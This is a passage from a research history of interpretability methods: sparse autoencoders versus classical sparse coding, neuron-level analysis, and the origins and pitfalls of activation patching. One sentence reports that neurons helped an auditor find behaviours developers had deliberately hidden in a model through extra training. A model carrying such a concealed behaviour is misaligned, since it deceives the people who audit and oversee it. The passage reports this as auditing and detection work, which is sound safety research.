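No one can say what percentage of the growth came from each part, because the parts depended on each other. Researchers needed both a reason to train a huge dictionary and the computing budget to do it. But one can ask which part was missing at each stage.

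Yun and colleagues had the computing power and technique to scale dictionary learning further, but lacked a reason to. They needed only one consumer graphics card, and the sparse autoencoder was already ten years old. They offered dictionary learning as a tool for visualising what a transformer represents, and a few hundred clear examples are enough for that. But if a network holds many more features than it has dimensions, a small dictionary misses most of them, and a researcher checking a model for dangerous behaviour needs to find as many as possible. The later papers all open with superposition or polysemantic neurons, except the one by Gao and colleagues, who argue that very large autoencoders are needed to capture a model's many concepts.

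The superposition framing also influenced the choice of method. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary learning algorithms before settling on the autoencoder, partly because it could handle much more data. They also worried that the classic algorithms were too strong and might recover features that the network could not read. An autoencoder resembles a layer of the network, so it should find roughly what the network can use. This argument makes sense only if one thinks of features as things the network stores and retrieves. A researcher who wanted the most accurate sparse description would have preferred the stronger algorithm.

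The framing also suggested an alternative to dictionary learning, which was to train networks without superposition. Elhage and colleagues had proposed this, and Anthropic spent considerable time on it before giving it up. Bricken and colleagues explain the failure with a network that has a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds to one feature, the network predicts that feature's word perfectly but has to guess among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two features, the network always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that mixes two features, even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's team with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still treating them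 as one option among several.

The constraints later became money, staff and access to models. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an autoencoder with 100 features per neuron for a 10,000-neuron layer would have about 20 billion parameters, and that training it might cost more than training the language model. They concluded that much of interpretability would now depend on solving a hard engineering problem of the kind large AI companies are good at. Scaling then became a major priority for Anthropic's team. *Scaling Monosemanticity* has 26 authors, including Hoagy Cunningham, who had led the rival paper the year before. Only people with access to the internal activations of Claude or GPT-4 could have done this work.

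The best argument that dictionary learning would have been scaled to large language models anyway starts with Olshausen, who helped invent sparse coding. By 2021 Olshausen had already applied it to a transformer, and was working with a doctoral student who wanted to connect neuroscience with deep learning. Interest in language models also surged after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the first experiments were cheap. Sharkey guessed that Conjecture's report sped up progress by 0.1 to 4 months, which suggests that Sharkey, too, expected other people to do similar work soon.

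Two teams published within a month of each other in 2023. Both had started from Elhage and colleagues' paper, and Cunningham and colleagues, with Sharkey as supervisor, also built directly on Conjecture's report. Their timing shows that the next step was fairly obvious to anyone who already accepted the superposition framing, but it is weak evidence about what would have happened without that framing.

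The best argument on the other side is that the work stalled when it could have continued. After Yun and colleagues' paper, 21 months passed before Conjecture's report, although the method was public, cheap and backed by two famous researchers. Cunningham and colleagues knew of only a "limited number" of earlier attempts to learn such dictionaries from trained models, and named just Yun and colleagues and Sharkey's team. Academic groups could have continued with small models, but would probably have had no access to the activations of the largest. The companies with access needed a reason to spend heavily on a method with no obvious product. Their interpretability teams gave safety as the reason, since understanding what a model represents might help to make it safe.

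Without the alignment community, somebody would probably still have trained sparse autoencoders on small language models by about 2025, but it seems much less likely that anyone would have built dictionaries with tens of millions of features for commercial models by mid-2024. The alignment framing and the resources it attracted deserve credit for that difference, though its value depends on whether the features are as meaningful as they first appeared. Little of the gain came from rediscovery, since the people who scaled dictionary learning knew where it came from, and one of them had gone to its inventor to study it.

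## What sparse coding already knew, and how well sparse autoencoders have held up

Replacing sparse coding's search with a trained encoder loses some accuracy, and this loss is called the amortisation gap. Sparse coding researchers were trying to shrink it long before anyone trained a dictionary on a language model. In 2010 Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun trained an encoder in which each layer imitates one step of the search. It needed 10 to 20 layers to match a search of more than a hundred steps. The sparse autoencoders that alignment researchers scaled up from 2023 had single-layer encoders.

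Alignment researchers knew that using a simple encoder reduced accuracy, but not by how much, or whether the older methods would have done better on a large model. In 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried keeping an autoencoder's dictionary and replacing its encoder with a search.

### Why one pass is not enough

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the amortisation gap can't be zero. Their theorem assumes that N features are stored in M dimensions, where M is smaller than N but at least K log(N/K), and that at most K features are present at once, with K at least 2. It also assumes that the features' directions are spread out well enough for a search to recover every combination. Even then, an encoder that takes weighted sums of an activation's entries and applies a rule such as ReLU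 will get some combinations wrong.

A small example shows the problem. Draw three arrows of length 1 from the centre of a circle, 120 degrees apart, and let each stand for a feature whose strength can't be negative. If at most two features are present, any point in the plane has only one possible description, because it lies between only one pair of arrows. A search will find that description. An encoder that uses the arrows as its weights does worse:

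| Features present | True strengths | Encoder's readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at strength 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2, both at strength 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Feature 1 at strength 1, feature 2 at 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0, 0 |

In the last row, the encoder misses feature 2 altogether because each feature subtracts half its strength from the other two readings. ReLU removes this error when the other features are absent, by setting their negative readings to zero, but the readings of any that are present still come out too low.

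Other weights wouldn't solve the problem. For the first reading to be right when feature 1 occurs with either feature 2 or feature 3, neither of those two can contribute to it. But the three arrows add up to zero, so their contributions to any weighted sum do too. If features 2 and 3 contribute nothing, neither does feature 1, and the encoder can't detect it. The general proof uses the same idea. Perfect recovery would require N readings that don't interfere with one another, but weighted sums of M numbers can provide at most M.

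The theorem is a worst-case result. It guarantees that the encoder will fail on some combinations, but not that the failures will be large or common. Earlier theorems showed that a one-layer encoder can recover most randomly drawn combinations if its weights start close to the right dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues explain that the two kinds of result are compatible. The theorem doesn't apply to encoders with several layers, such as Gregor and LeCun's.

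O'Neill and colleagues tested how much the gap matters on typical data using a synthetic dataset with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three present at a time. Each method had to learn both the dictionary and the feature strengths from 1,024 examples. The strengths found by sparse coding correlated with the true ones over 10% better than those from a sparse autoencoder, and also better than those from an encoder with an extra hidden layer. Sparse coding also did better than the autoencoder in nearly every other combination of sizes they tried.

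Sparse coding's advantage disappeared on a real language model. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 features each on activations from GPT-2, then scored how well automated descriptions of 500 features from each dictionary predicted those features' activity. The median score was about 0.6 out of 1 for both sparse coding and the ordinary autoencoder, and 0.83 for the encoder with the extra layer. They suspect that they trained the sparse coding model poorly, which is plausible, since they had not optimised it for an experiment of that size.

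They also took the score of 0.83 as evidence that interpretable features don't require simple encoders. But Anthropic's team had worried that a strong encoder might find features that the network can't access. A description score doesn't test this, and random networks score almost as well as trained ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in several other methods, and proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives.

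### New combinations of familiar concepts

Suppose that a language model stores a million concepts, of which 100 are present at a time. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, estimate how many dimensions it takes to recover them. With n concepts and k present at once, the estimates are

sparse coding: k × ln(n/k) = 100 × 9.2 ≈ 920

linear probes: (k²/ln k) × ln(n/k) = 2,170 × 9.2 ≈ 20,000.

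They give 4,096 dimensions as a typical size for a language model's activations, which is enough for sparse coding but far too few for reading every concept with a linear probe. A model can therefore represent concepts as directions that add up, even if weighted sums can't recover them all. Barin-Pacela and colleagues think researchers routinely confuse these two properties.

Both formulas leave out a constant factor. In the paper's experiments, the factor for sparse coding was about 2, which raises 920 to about 1,840, and the argument still holds. The formula for probes is a lower limit that other researchers proved, and its constant depends on how much error one accepts. If that constant were below about a fifth, the formula would no longer rule out probes in 4,096 dimensions.

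The paper's main experiments used synthetic data to test new combinations of familiar concepts. One concept appeared only with concepts from the first half of a list during training, and only with concepts from the second half during testing. A classifier had to tell whether that concept's strength was above 0.5. It could do well in training by relying on the accompanying concepts, but would then fail when they changed in the test.

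With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions and ten present at a time, classical dictionary learning scored about 0.98 for recovery when given 1,000 examples. A score of 1 means that every learned feature tracks a true one perfectly. The best autoencoders stayed between 0.35 and 0.45, even with 100,000 examples. On the new combinations, a classifier using the sparse coding features was 88% accurate, compared with 68% for a linear probe on the activations. Every type of autoencoder did worse than the probe.

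The main fault in the sparse autoencoders that Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested was in the dictionary, although O'Neill and colleagues' theorem suggests it would be in the encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each autoencoder's dictionary and replaced the encoder with a search. For most types of autoencoder this made little difference. Recovery scores were between about 0.15 and 0.4 either way, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for a dictionary learned in the classical way. The autoencoders' dictionary entries had the right length but pointed in the wrong directions, which no search can correct. When the researchers supplied the true dictionary, a classifier using the search's results was about 97% accurate on new combinations at every size they tested.

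The k-sparse autoencoder, the type OpenAI used on GPT-4, was the one important exception. With 100 concepts, about 90% of its dictionary entries pointed close to a true direction, and a search using that dictionary scored 0.87. But only about half of the features its encoder activated were really present, so the encoder was a large part of the problem for this design, at least on a small scale.

### The old method also fails on a large scale

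Classical dictionary learning stopped working when the number of concepts grew. With up to 500 concepts, it was more accurate than the linear probe on new combinations (92% against 83%). With 5,000, its dictionary entries had an average cosine of only about 0.25 with the true directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The k-sparse autoencoder lost its advantage too, and only 3% of the features it activated were correct. With 10,000 concepts, classical dictionary learning had a recovery score of about 0.3 and did worse than the probe.

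So alignment researchers did not overlook a method that was ready to use. The dictionaries they built for commercial models had millions of entries, and sparse coding researchers had not shown that their algorithms would find the right entries at that size. The older algorithms also required more computation. A search usually takes 100 to 300 steps per activation, and each step requires at least as much arithmetic as one pass through an autoencoder's encoder.

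However, Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested scale with only 5,000 training examples, whatever the number of concepts. Each example contains ten concepts, so a given concept occurs in about 500 examples when there are 100 concepts, but in only about five when there are 10,000. In their results with 100 concepts, classical dictionary learning improves sharply once it has enough data. Part of its collapse at scale may therefore come from a shortage of examples, which a company with billions of activations would not have. This remains unsettled because nobody has run the classical method on a dictionary of millions of entries with that much data.

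The comparison on real models was much closer. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers to sort eight kinds of text, such as news by topic and product reviews by rating. They used activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 2,048 and 16,384 features. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed activations | 92.21 | 95.62 |
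| Sparse autoencoder features | 92.21 | 94.63 |
| Sparse coding features | 92.38 | 95.79 |

On Gemma, sparse coding did better than the autoencoder on all eight datasets and better than unprocessed activations on six. Its average advantage over unprocessed activations was less than 0.2 points on both models. These datasets have no held-out combinations of concepts, so they can't be used to test whether autoencoders fail on new combinations in real text. The results show that a search is practical with 16,384 features, but someone who only wants a classifier would gain almost nothing from it.

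David Klindt worked on both this paper and the theorem. Both papers report that autoencoders recover features badly, but they share methods and assumptions, including randomly generated dictionaries and features that combine strictly by addition. Independent confirmation would need a different kind of data.

Researchers have also used the older theory to improve autoencoders. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, start from the statistical view of sparse coding, in which the penalty on feature strengths expresses an assumption about which strengths are likely. Ordinary autoencoders apply that penalty to each patch of an image separately, which implicitly assumes that grass in one patch makes grass in the next no more likely. As a result, they often split one object among several features.

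Mencattini and colleagues added a term that encourages neighbouring patches to share features, borrowing from an established method in computer vision. This improved recovery of the true concepts in 288 of 300 tests on synthetic data. On a real image network, the features matched whole objects and regions better but reconstructed fine detail somewhat less well. One of the researchers was Francesco Locatello, who had proved the impossibility theorem for disentanglement, so the project is an example of what people who know the earlier work can add to a method that others popularised.

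### Detection, steering and circuit tracing

Most users of interpretability tools care more about using features than about recovering the true ones. In early 2025, three groups tested whether sparse autoencoders help with practical tasks, and all three got discouraging results.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested detection in conditions where a ready-made set of meaningful features ought to help a classifier: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. Autoencoder features sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. The team included Neel Nanda, a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability, so this criticism came from inside the newer community.

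AxBench, a benchmark that researchers in Stanford's natural language processing group published in January 2025, covers steering as well as concept detection. The steering task tests whether a method can make a model write about a chosen concept while still following instructions and writing fluently. Asking the model in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

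In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, published negative results on autoencoders. It had tried to detect harmful requests to a language model, including requests in styles not seen in training. Linear probes on the model's activations did better than probes on autoencoder features. The team concluded that it should put less effort into basic research on autoencoders, though it did not call them useless. This was a change for the team, which had released a large public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models the year before.

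All these tests used concepts that the researchers had already named, and most had labelled examples. A probe can use the labels to find the best direction for the task, while an autoencoder has to learn its features before the task is specified. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* bases its defence on this distinction, arguing that autoencoders are poor tools for acting on known concepts but useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. The distinction is reasonable and matches the original reason for building large dictionaries. But success at discovery is harder to measure, because no one has a list of the concepts that a good method should have found.

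The best-known success came from Anthropic in the same month as DeepMind's negative results. Its researchers used a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to trace step by step how Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches an answer. An autoencoder rebuilds an activation from sparse features, whereas a transcoder uses sparse features to imitate a layer's calculation. A cross-layer transcoder does this for many layers at once, so researchers can follow how one feature influences another.

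In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace showed features for Texas becoming active between the features for Dallas and the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. A probe could have shown that information about Texas was present, but only if somebody had first thought to look for it. Here the dictionary supplied the intermediate step, and the intervention confirmed that the model used it.

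The method's advantage over simpler units was less clear. Arora and colleagues point out that Anthropic's paper on the method leaves out the obvious comparison, which is to use the same tracing procedure with ordinary neurons in place of the transcoder's features. The paper reports only a version that selected neurons by how active they were.

### The return to neurons

Arora and colleagues made a comparison of this kind, but first found a fault in how earlier studies had used neurons as a baseline. A layer computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them to produce its output. The earlier studies had treated entries of this output as the neurons. Circuits built from the activations themselves were about a hundred times smaller.

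Their main test used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and sentences in which the model has to choose a singular or plural verb. They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones, and replaced all the others with their average values. With a better way of estimating these effects, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost exactly. Circuits made of autoencoder features had to be about the same size. The autoencoder therefore gave no advantage in sparsity, which had been one of the main reasons for using it.

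They then repeated Anthropic's Dallas example on a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. Automatic tracing found 257 influential neurons, and the researchers picked 23 of them by hand. These fell into six groups much like those in Anthropic's trace, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Adjusting a single neuron in the capital group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions.

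This is good evidence that neurons can support the same kind of explanation. But picking 23 matching neurons out of 257 is easier for people who already know which groups Anthropic found. Adjusting one group, the one for the idea of a state, did not change the model's top answer. Arora and colleagues also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

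Cammarata and the company Goodfire studied how many neurons people can understand. In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI in which a language model described another model's neurons, and only about 1.7% of them were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and says the result depends on how weak an activation one counts and what one considers a single job. The increase since 2023 partly reflects better tools and newer models, so it doesn't show that the early researchers misread the models they had.

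The companion paper reports more exact tests on a related model. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the network they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, but the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task easier than telling apart passages on similar subjects. In a harder test, the second model used the description to estimate the neuron's activity word by word. Replacing the neuron's strongest activations with those estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

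Besides the objection that neurons mix concepts, the Anthropic study by Shone and Dunlap tested two others. The first came from earlier researchers, who thought that models change how they represent a concept from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. The second objection was that facts are spread across many neurons. This turned out to be true, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

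*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons in safety work. Neurons chosen for the task generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples, which is the same weakness that Kantamneni and colleagues found in autoencoders. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that developers had hidden in a model through extra training. Their advantage over autoencoders is that they are already part of the model and need no further training.

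### Do the neuron findings remove the need for dictionaries?

Researchers turned to dictionaries because they thought neurons were unreadable mixtures. If most neurons in a modern language model have one main role, that reason is much weaker for the layers that contain neurons. A learned dictionary also never reconstructs the activations perfectly, which leaves part of the model's behaviour unexplained, and it may divide one concept among several features. Neurons have no reconstruction error because they are the model's own parts. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing every new dictionary method with neurons, and omitting that comparison is now hard to justify.

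The case does not extend to every part of a model. Each neuron passes through its own nonlinear rule, which encourages concepts to line up with individual neurons. The residual stream, the running total that connects the layers, has no such rule for its separate entries, so its coordinates have no special status. Finding unnamed concepts there still requires something like a dictionary. Many of the largest dictionaries, including the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, used activations from the residual stream.

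Changes in the models may also explain part of the disagreement. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer designs, in which one set of values switches another on or off, may have made neurons sparser. A dictionary may have been the right tool for the one-layer model Anthropic studied in 2023 but less necessary for Llama or Qwen. The new studies don't show how much of the disagreement comes from newer models rather than better tools, since none of them applied its tools to the 2023 model.

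The best remaining argument for dictionaries is that they are better than neurons at finding concepts nobody had named in advance, but none of these studies has tested this. Arora and colleagues compared the two on a grammatical choice with a known answer, and then on a question whose intermediate steps Anthropic had already published.

### Gains and avoidable delay

The scientific gain from sparse autoencoders is real, though smaller than it seemed in 2024. They found recognisable features that their users had not thought to look for, and they gave critics something specific enough to test. Those tests have shown that good reconstruction and readable descriptions don't guarantee that a dictionary is correct. They have also raised a sharper question for sparse coding about how to learn an accurate dictionary for a very large number of concepts. Sparse coding researchers had studied when this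 is possible in theory, but had not solved it at the scale of a language model.

Sparse autoencoders have so far brought modest practical gains. Circuit tracing is the best example, and researchers can now reproduce part of it using neurons, without training a dictionary. For detecting or steering towards a known concept, prompts, probes and differences between average activations take less compute and usually work better.

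Most of the avoidable delay came from missing comparisons. About fifteen months passed between Anthropic's first dictionary paper in October 2023 and AxBench. Linear probes were the standard tool of NLP interpretability, and a researcher from that field would probably have compared dictionaries with them from the start. The result would have discouraged some of the work on detection and steering, perhaps saving the teams involved most of a year. The large companies would probably have built dictionaries anyway, because they wanted to find concepts they had no labels for.

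A closer reading of the sparse coding literature would have saved less time, because Anthropic's team had already tried the stronger algorithms. Adopting the k-sparse design or a deeper encoder earlier might have given somewhat better features, but judging by results on synthetic data, it would not have fixed the dictionaries at the sizes that mattered.

Neglecting neurons may have been the most damaging mistake, but it came from alignment researchers' early work on image networks, not from ignorance of sparse coding.

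## Activation patching: one method, several inventions

Probes and dictionaries describe the information a network contains, but a researcher has to change an activation to show that the network uses that information. The usual method is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the network into another.

Suppose a language model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It should continue with "Mary". Researchers often score this by taking the model's logit for "Mary", the raw number it later turns into a probability, and subtracting its logit for "John". Patching then takes three runs:

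1. In the clean run, the model reads the original sentence and the researcher saves its activations. The score is 3.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads a changed sentence, such as one in which Mary gives the drink. The score is −1.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the changed sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with the saved one and lets the model compute the rest. The score is 2.

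The result is the share of the lost score that the one activation brings back:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75.

Repeating this for each part of the model shows where the relevant information is. The shares don't have to add up to 1, because two parts may carry the same information, or a late part may pass on what an early one supplied.

Researchers can also copy activations in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the two directions can give different results. If either of two components is enough to produce "Mary", restoring one brings that answer back, but corrupting one leaves it unchanged. If both are necessary, corrupting one destroys the answer, and restoring one does not recover it.

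### Two papers in April 2020

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, took the idea from medical statistics. Suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, they take aspirin for the pain, and the aspirin also affects their illness. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect on the illness from its indirect effect through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues applied this analysis to language models, with parts of the model in the role of the aspirin.

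One of their prompts was "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They measured the indirect effect of a single neuron by leaving "nurse" in the sentence and setting the neuron to the value it would have had with "man".

They did the same with attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect on gender bias as changing all of them. They also repeated the analysis on a GPT-2 with random weights, where the effects were far smaller and did not concentrate in a few heads. An NLP team therefore ran this kind of control in 2020, five years before anyone ran it on sparse autoencoders at scale.

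In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) asked whether a network follows a particular algorithm. If someone is dancing, they are moving, but adding "not" reverses the direction, so if someone is not moving, they are not dancing. A simple algorithm for such problems finds how the two words are related and reverses the relation if the sentences contain "not". If BERT stores the relation in some activation, replacing that activation with one from a problem with the opposite relation should change BERT's answer in the same way that changing the relation would change the algorithm's.

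Geiger and colleagues called the swap an interchange intervention. They made about 7 million swaps at one location, one for every pair of their 2,678 problems, and then searched for groups of problems in which every swap had the predicted result. The four groups they describe were small, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 problems, but by their calculation groups larger than 20 would almost never arise if the swaps had random effects. They concluded only that BERT "partially" implements the algorithm.

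The two papers appeared in the same month, and the one by Geiger and colleagues already cites Vig and colleagues. Both facts fit Potts's account of an independent rediscovery, which is probably correct. The idea of intervening on activations was older. Both papers cite a 2018 study in which Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used probes to adjust a language model's internal states, which improved its grammar.

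### Noise, paths and whole hypotheses

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used patching to find where a model recalls facts. For example, the model should complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the activations for "Space Needle" before the first layer, then restored one clean activation at a time. They called this causal tracing. Using noise meant they didn't have to write a matching second sentence for every fact.

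Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last part of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, or nearly half. Meng and colleagues had expected strong effects just before the answer, but not this early in the sentence.

Alignment researchers then developed the method in two directions. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues, working mainly at Redwood Research, studied sentences like the one about Mary and John. Ordinary patching measures a head's direct effect on the output together with its effect through later heads. To separate the two, they developed path patching, which lets the new activation through only along chosen connections and keeps the other heads at their original values.

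They started at the output and worked backwards, looking for heads that wrote the name, then for heads that influenced those. They ended with a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads copied the name only when the researchers disabled the heads that usually did so, and others made the right answer less likely. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the technique to state and test the claim that a behaviour depends only on certain paths. The people they thanked for comments on a draft included Casper, who had criticised the community's insularity two months before.

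In December 2022 Lawrence Chan and others at Redwood published causal scrubbing, a method for testing an entire explanation at once. A researcher writes down what each part of the network is supposed to compute. The algorithm then replaces activations throughout the network with activations from other inputs, which it picks at random from those that should make no difference if the explanation is right. An explanation scores higher when the network keeps more of its performance.

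| Version | Part replaced | Replacement | Measure | New element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues, 2020 | Neurons or attention weights | Values from a text with another gender | Relative change in the odds of two continuations | Mediation analysis of parts of a language model |
| Geiger and colleagues, 2020 | One activation in BERT | The same activation from another problem | Whether the answer matches an algorithm's | A test of a specific algorithm |
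| Meng and colleagues, 2022 | One activation in a run with noise | Its clean value | Probability regained | No matching text needed |
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | A head's output along chosen paths | Its output for a sentence with random names | Change in logit difference | Direct effects separated from indirect ones |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2023 | Activations along any set of paths | Values from another input | Change in the behaviour | A general form for claims about paths |
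| Causal scrubbing, 2022 | Activations throughout the network | Values from inputs the explanation treats as equivalent | Performance kept | A test of a whole explanation |

### How the credit went astray

The research papers mostly recorded where the method came from. Meng and colleagues described causal tracing as mediation analysis and cited the 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues. Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both papers. Wang and colleagues wrote that path patching "generalizes" the method from the 2020 paper.

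According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide for newcomers to the field attributed activation patching to Meng and colleagues. They correct this in a footnote and credit the two 2020 papers. The guide also counted patching as mechanistic interpretability but excluded the paper it credited with the method. A reader who started with the guide would have had little reason to look for the earlier NLP work.

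The post that introduced causal scrubbing did not cite Geiger's work, and readers soon pointed out the similarity. A co-author replied that the team had known that work well before writing the post and thought its own method importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it. Without that reply, readers would have assumed that the team didn't know the work.

Causal scrubbing and Geiger's test differ in which activations the researcher can swap in. Suppose a network classifies film reviews, and a researcher thinks one head records only whether the review contains "not". In causal scrubbing, the researcher replaces the head's activation with one from another review that matches the first on this point, and the output should stay the same. In Geiger's test, the researcher can also use a review that doesn't match, and the output should change in the way the proposed algorithm predicts.

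Each method therefore accepts some explanations that the other rejects. If the explanation is that every part of the network records the whole review, causal scrubbing has nothing to replace and accepts it. Geiger's test can reject it, because replacing a part that really recorded everything should produce the other review's answer. However, causal scrubbing treats each route through the network separately, so it can combine activations from many more inputs and catch mistakes that Geiger's test misses, but this can make the work grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

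It took people a while to establish this. One alignment researcher first saw the two methods as the same idea with four differences in implementation. The researcher later found that one difference had disappeared, because newer work by Geiger's group allowed several swaps at once, and that another mattered more than it had seemed. The researcher was also developing a further method and had begun to suspect that it was very similar too. A comparison in the original post would have saved some of this work.

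In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) tested the method on artificial networks whose correct explanations they knew. They found that causal scrubbing could identify correct explanations and measure how wrong others were, but that it also had limitations.

### How the corrupted run and the score affect the result

Different versions of activation patching can lead to different conclusions about which parts of a model matter. Fred Zhang and Nanda found this in 2023 when they compared adding random noise with replacing words by similar ones, and also compared several ways of scoring the output. In tests of factual recall, noise made the middle layers that Meng and colleagues had identified stand out much more than word replacement did.

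One reason is that each corruption removes different information. If a researcher changes "Space Needle" to the name of another landmark, both runs contain a landmark. Patching finds the parts of the model that distinguish the two landmarks, and misses any part that only detects that the subject is a landmark. Noise may remove both kinds of information, so patching with noise can find both kinds of part. But noise can also produce activations unlike any the model normally computes, and the model's response to those may be weak evidence of how it ordinarily behaves.

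The sentence about Mary and John has the same problem. If Mary gives the drink instead of John, one name still occurs twice, so a head that only detects repetition behaves the same way in both runs. Wang and colleagues avoided this by using three unrelated names, so that no name repeats.

The score can matter just as much. Take the probabilities that Vig and colleagues reported for "nurse" and "man", and suppose that patching some component gives "he" and "she" 10% each. That third result is invented, but it shows how one patched run can support three different claims:

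| Score | "Nurse" | Patched | "Man" | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of "he" to "she" | 0.14 | 1 | 13.1 | 7% |
| Probability of "he" | 3.1% | 10% | 31.5% | 24% |
| Difference in logits | −1.98 | 0 | 2.57 | 43% |

The last row uses the logarithm of the ratio, which equals the difference in logits. A reader comparing a paper that uses ratios with one that uses logits might conclude that the component matters much less in one model than in the other.

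Scoring by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. If the corrupted run already gives that answer a probability near zero, restoring such a component can hardly lower it further, but the logit difference can keep falling. Zhang and Nanda generally recommended replacing words instead of adding noise, and scoring by logit difference.

This was largely a return to the corruption methods of 2020, when Vig and colleagues replaced "nurse" with "man" and Geiger and colleagues took activations from other real examples. Meng and colleagues introduced noise later, but they knew the earlier work and had one of its authors on the team, so ignorance cannot explain the change. Crediting them with the method may still have made noise look like the original and standard procedure. But Wang and colleagues had used replacement names by late 2022, so alignment researchers did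 not need the older papers to find the alternative.

### A fast approximation with an old formula

Patching is slow because each activation needs its own run. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so testing every head at every position in a 16-word sentence takes 2,304 patched runs. In early 2023 Nanda described a shortcut called attribution patching.

Let m(h) be the model's score on the corrupted text when one component has the activation h. Patching changes the score by m(h_clean) − m(h_corrupted). Over a short distance, a function changes by about its slope times the distance, so

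m(h_clean) − m(h_corrupted) ≈ (h_clean − h_corrupted) · ∇m(h_corrupted),

where ∇m is the list of slopes, one for each entry of h. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks, finds the slopes for all components together. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass therefore replace all 2,304 patches.

The approximation fails when the slope changes a lot between the two activations. Suppose the score is tanh(h), an S-shaped function that flattens near 1, and the activation h is 0 in one run and 2 in the other. The true change is tanh(2) − tanh(0) = 0.96. The slope is 1 at h = 0, which gives an estimate of 2.0, and 0.07 at h = 2, which gives 0.14. The estimate is therefore about twice the true change or about a seventh of it, depending on where the researcher measures the slope.

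This flattening, or saturation, happens in real models. A small change has little effect on a head that already gives nearly all its attention to one word, though a large change could redirect it. In 2024 János Kramár and others at Google DeepMind reduced the problem by recalculating the attention step exactly.

Another solution is to average the slope at several points. With five evenly spaced points from 0 to 2, and half weight for the two endpoints, the estimate is 0.96. This is the idea behind integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017 to show which parts of an input affect a network's answer. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that using the exact average slope between the activations from the two runs gives the same result as a swap.

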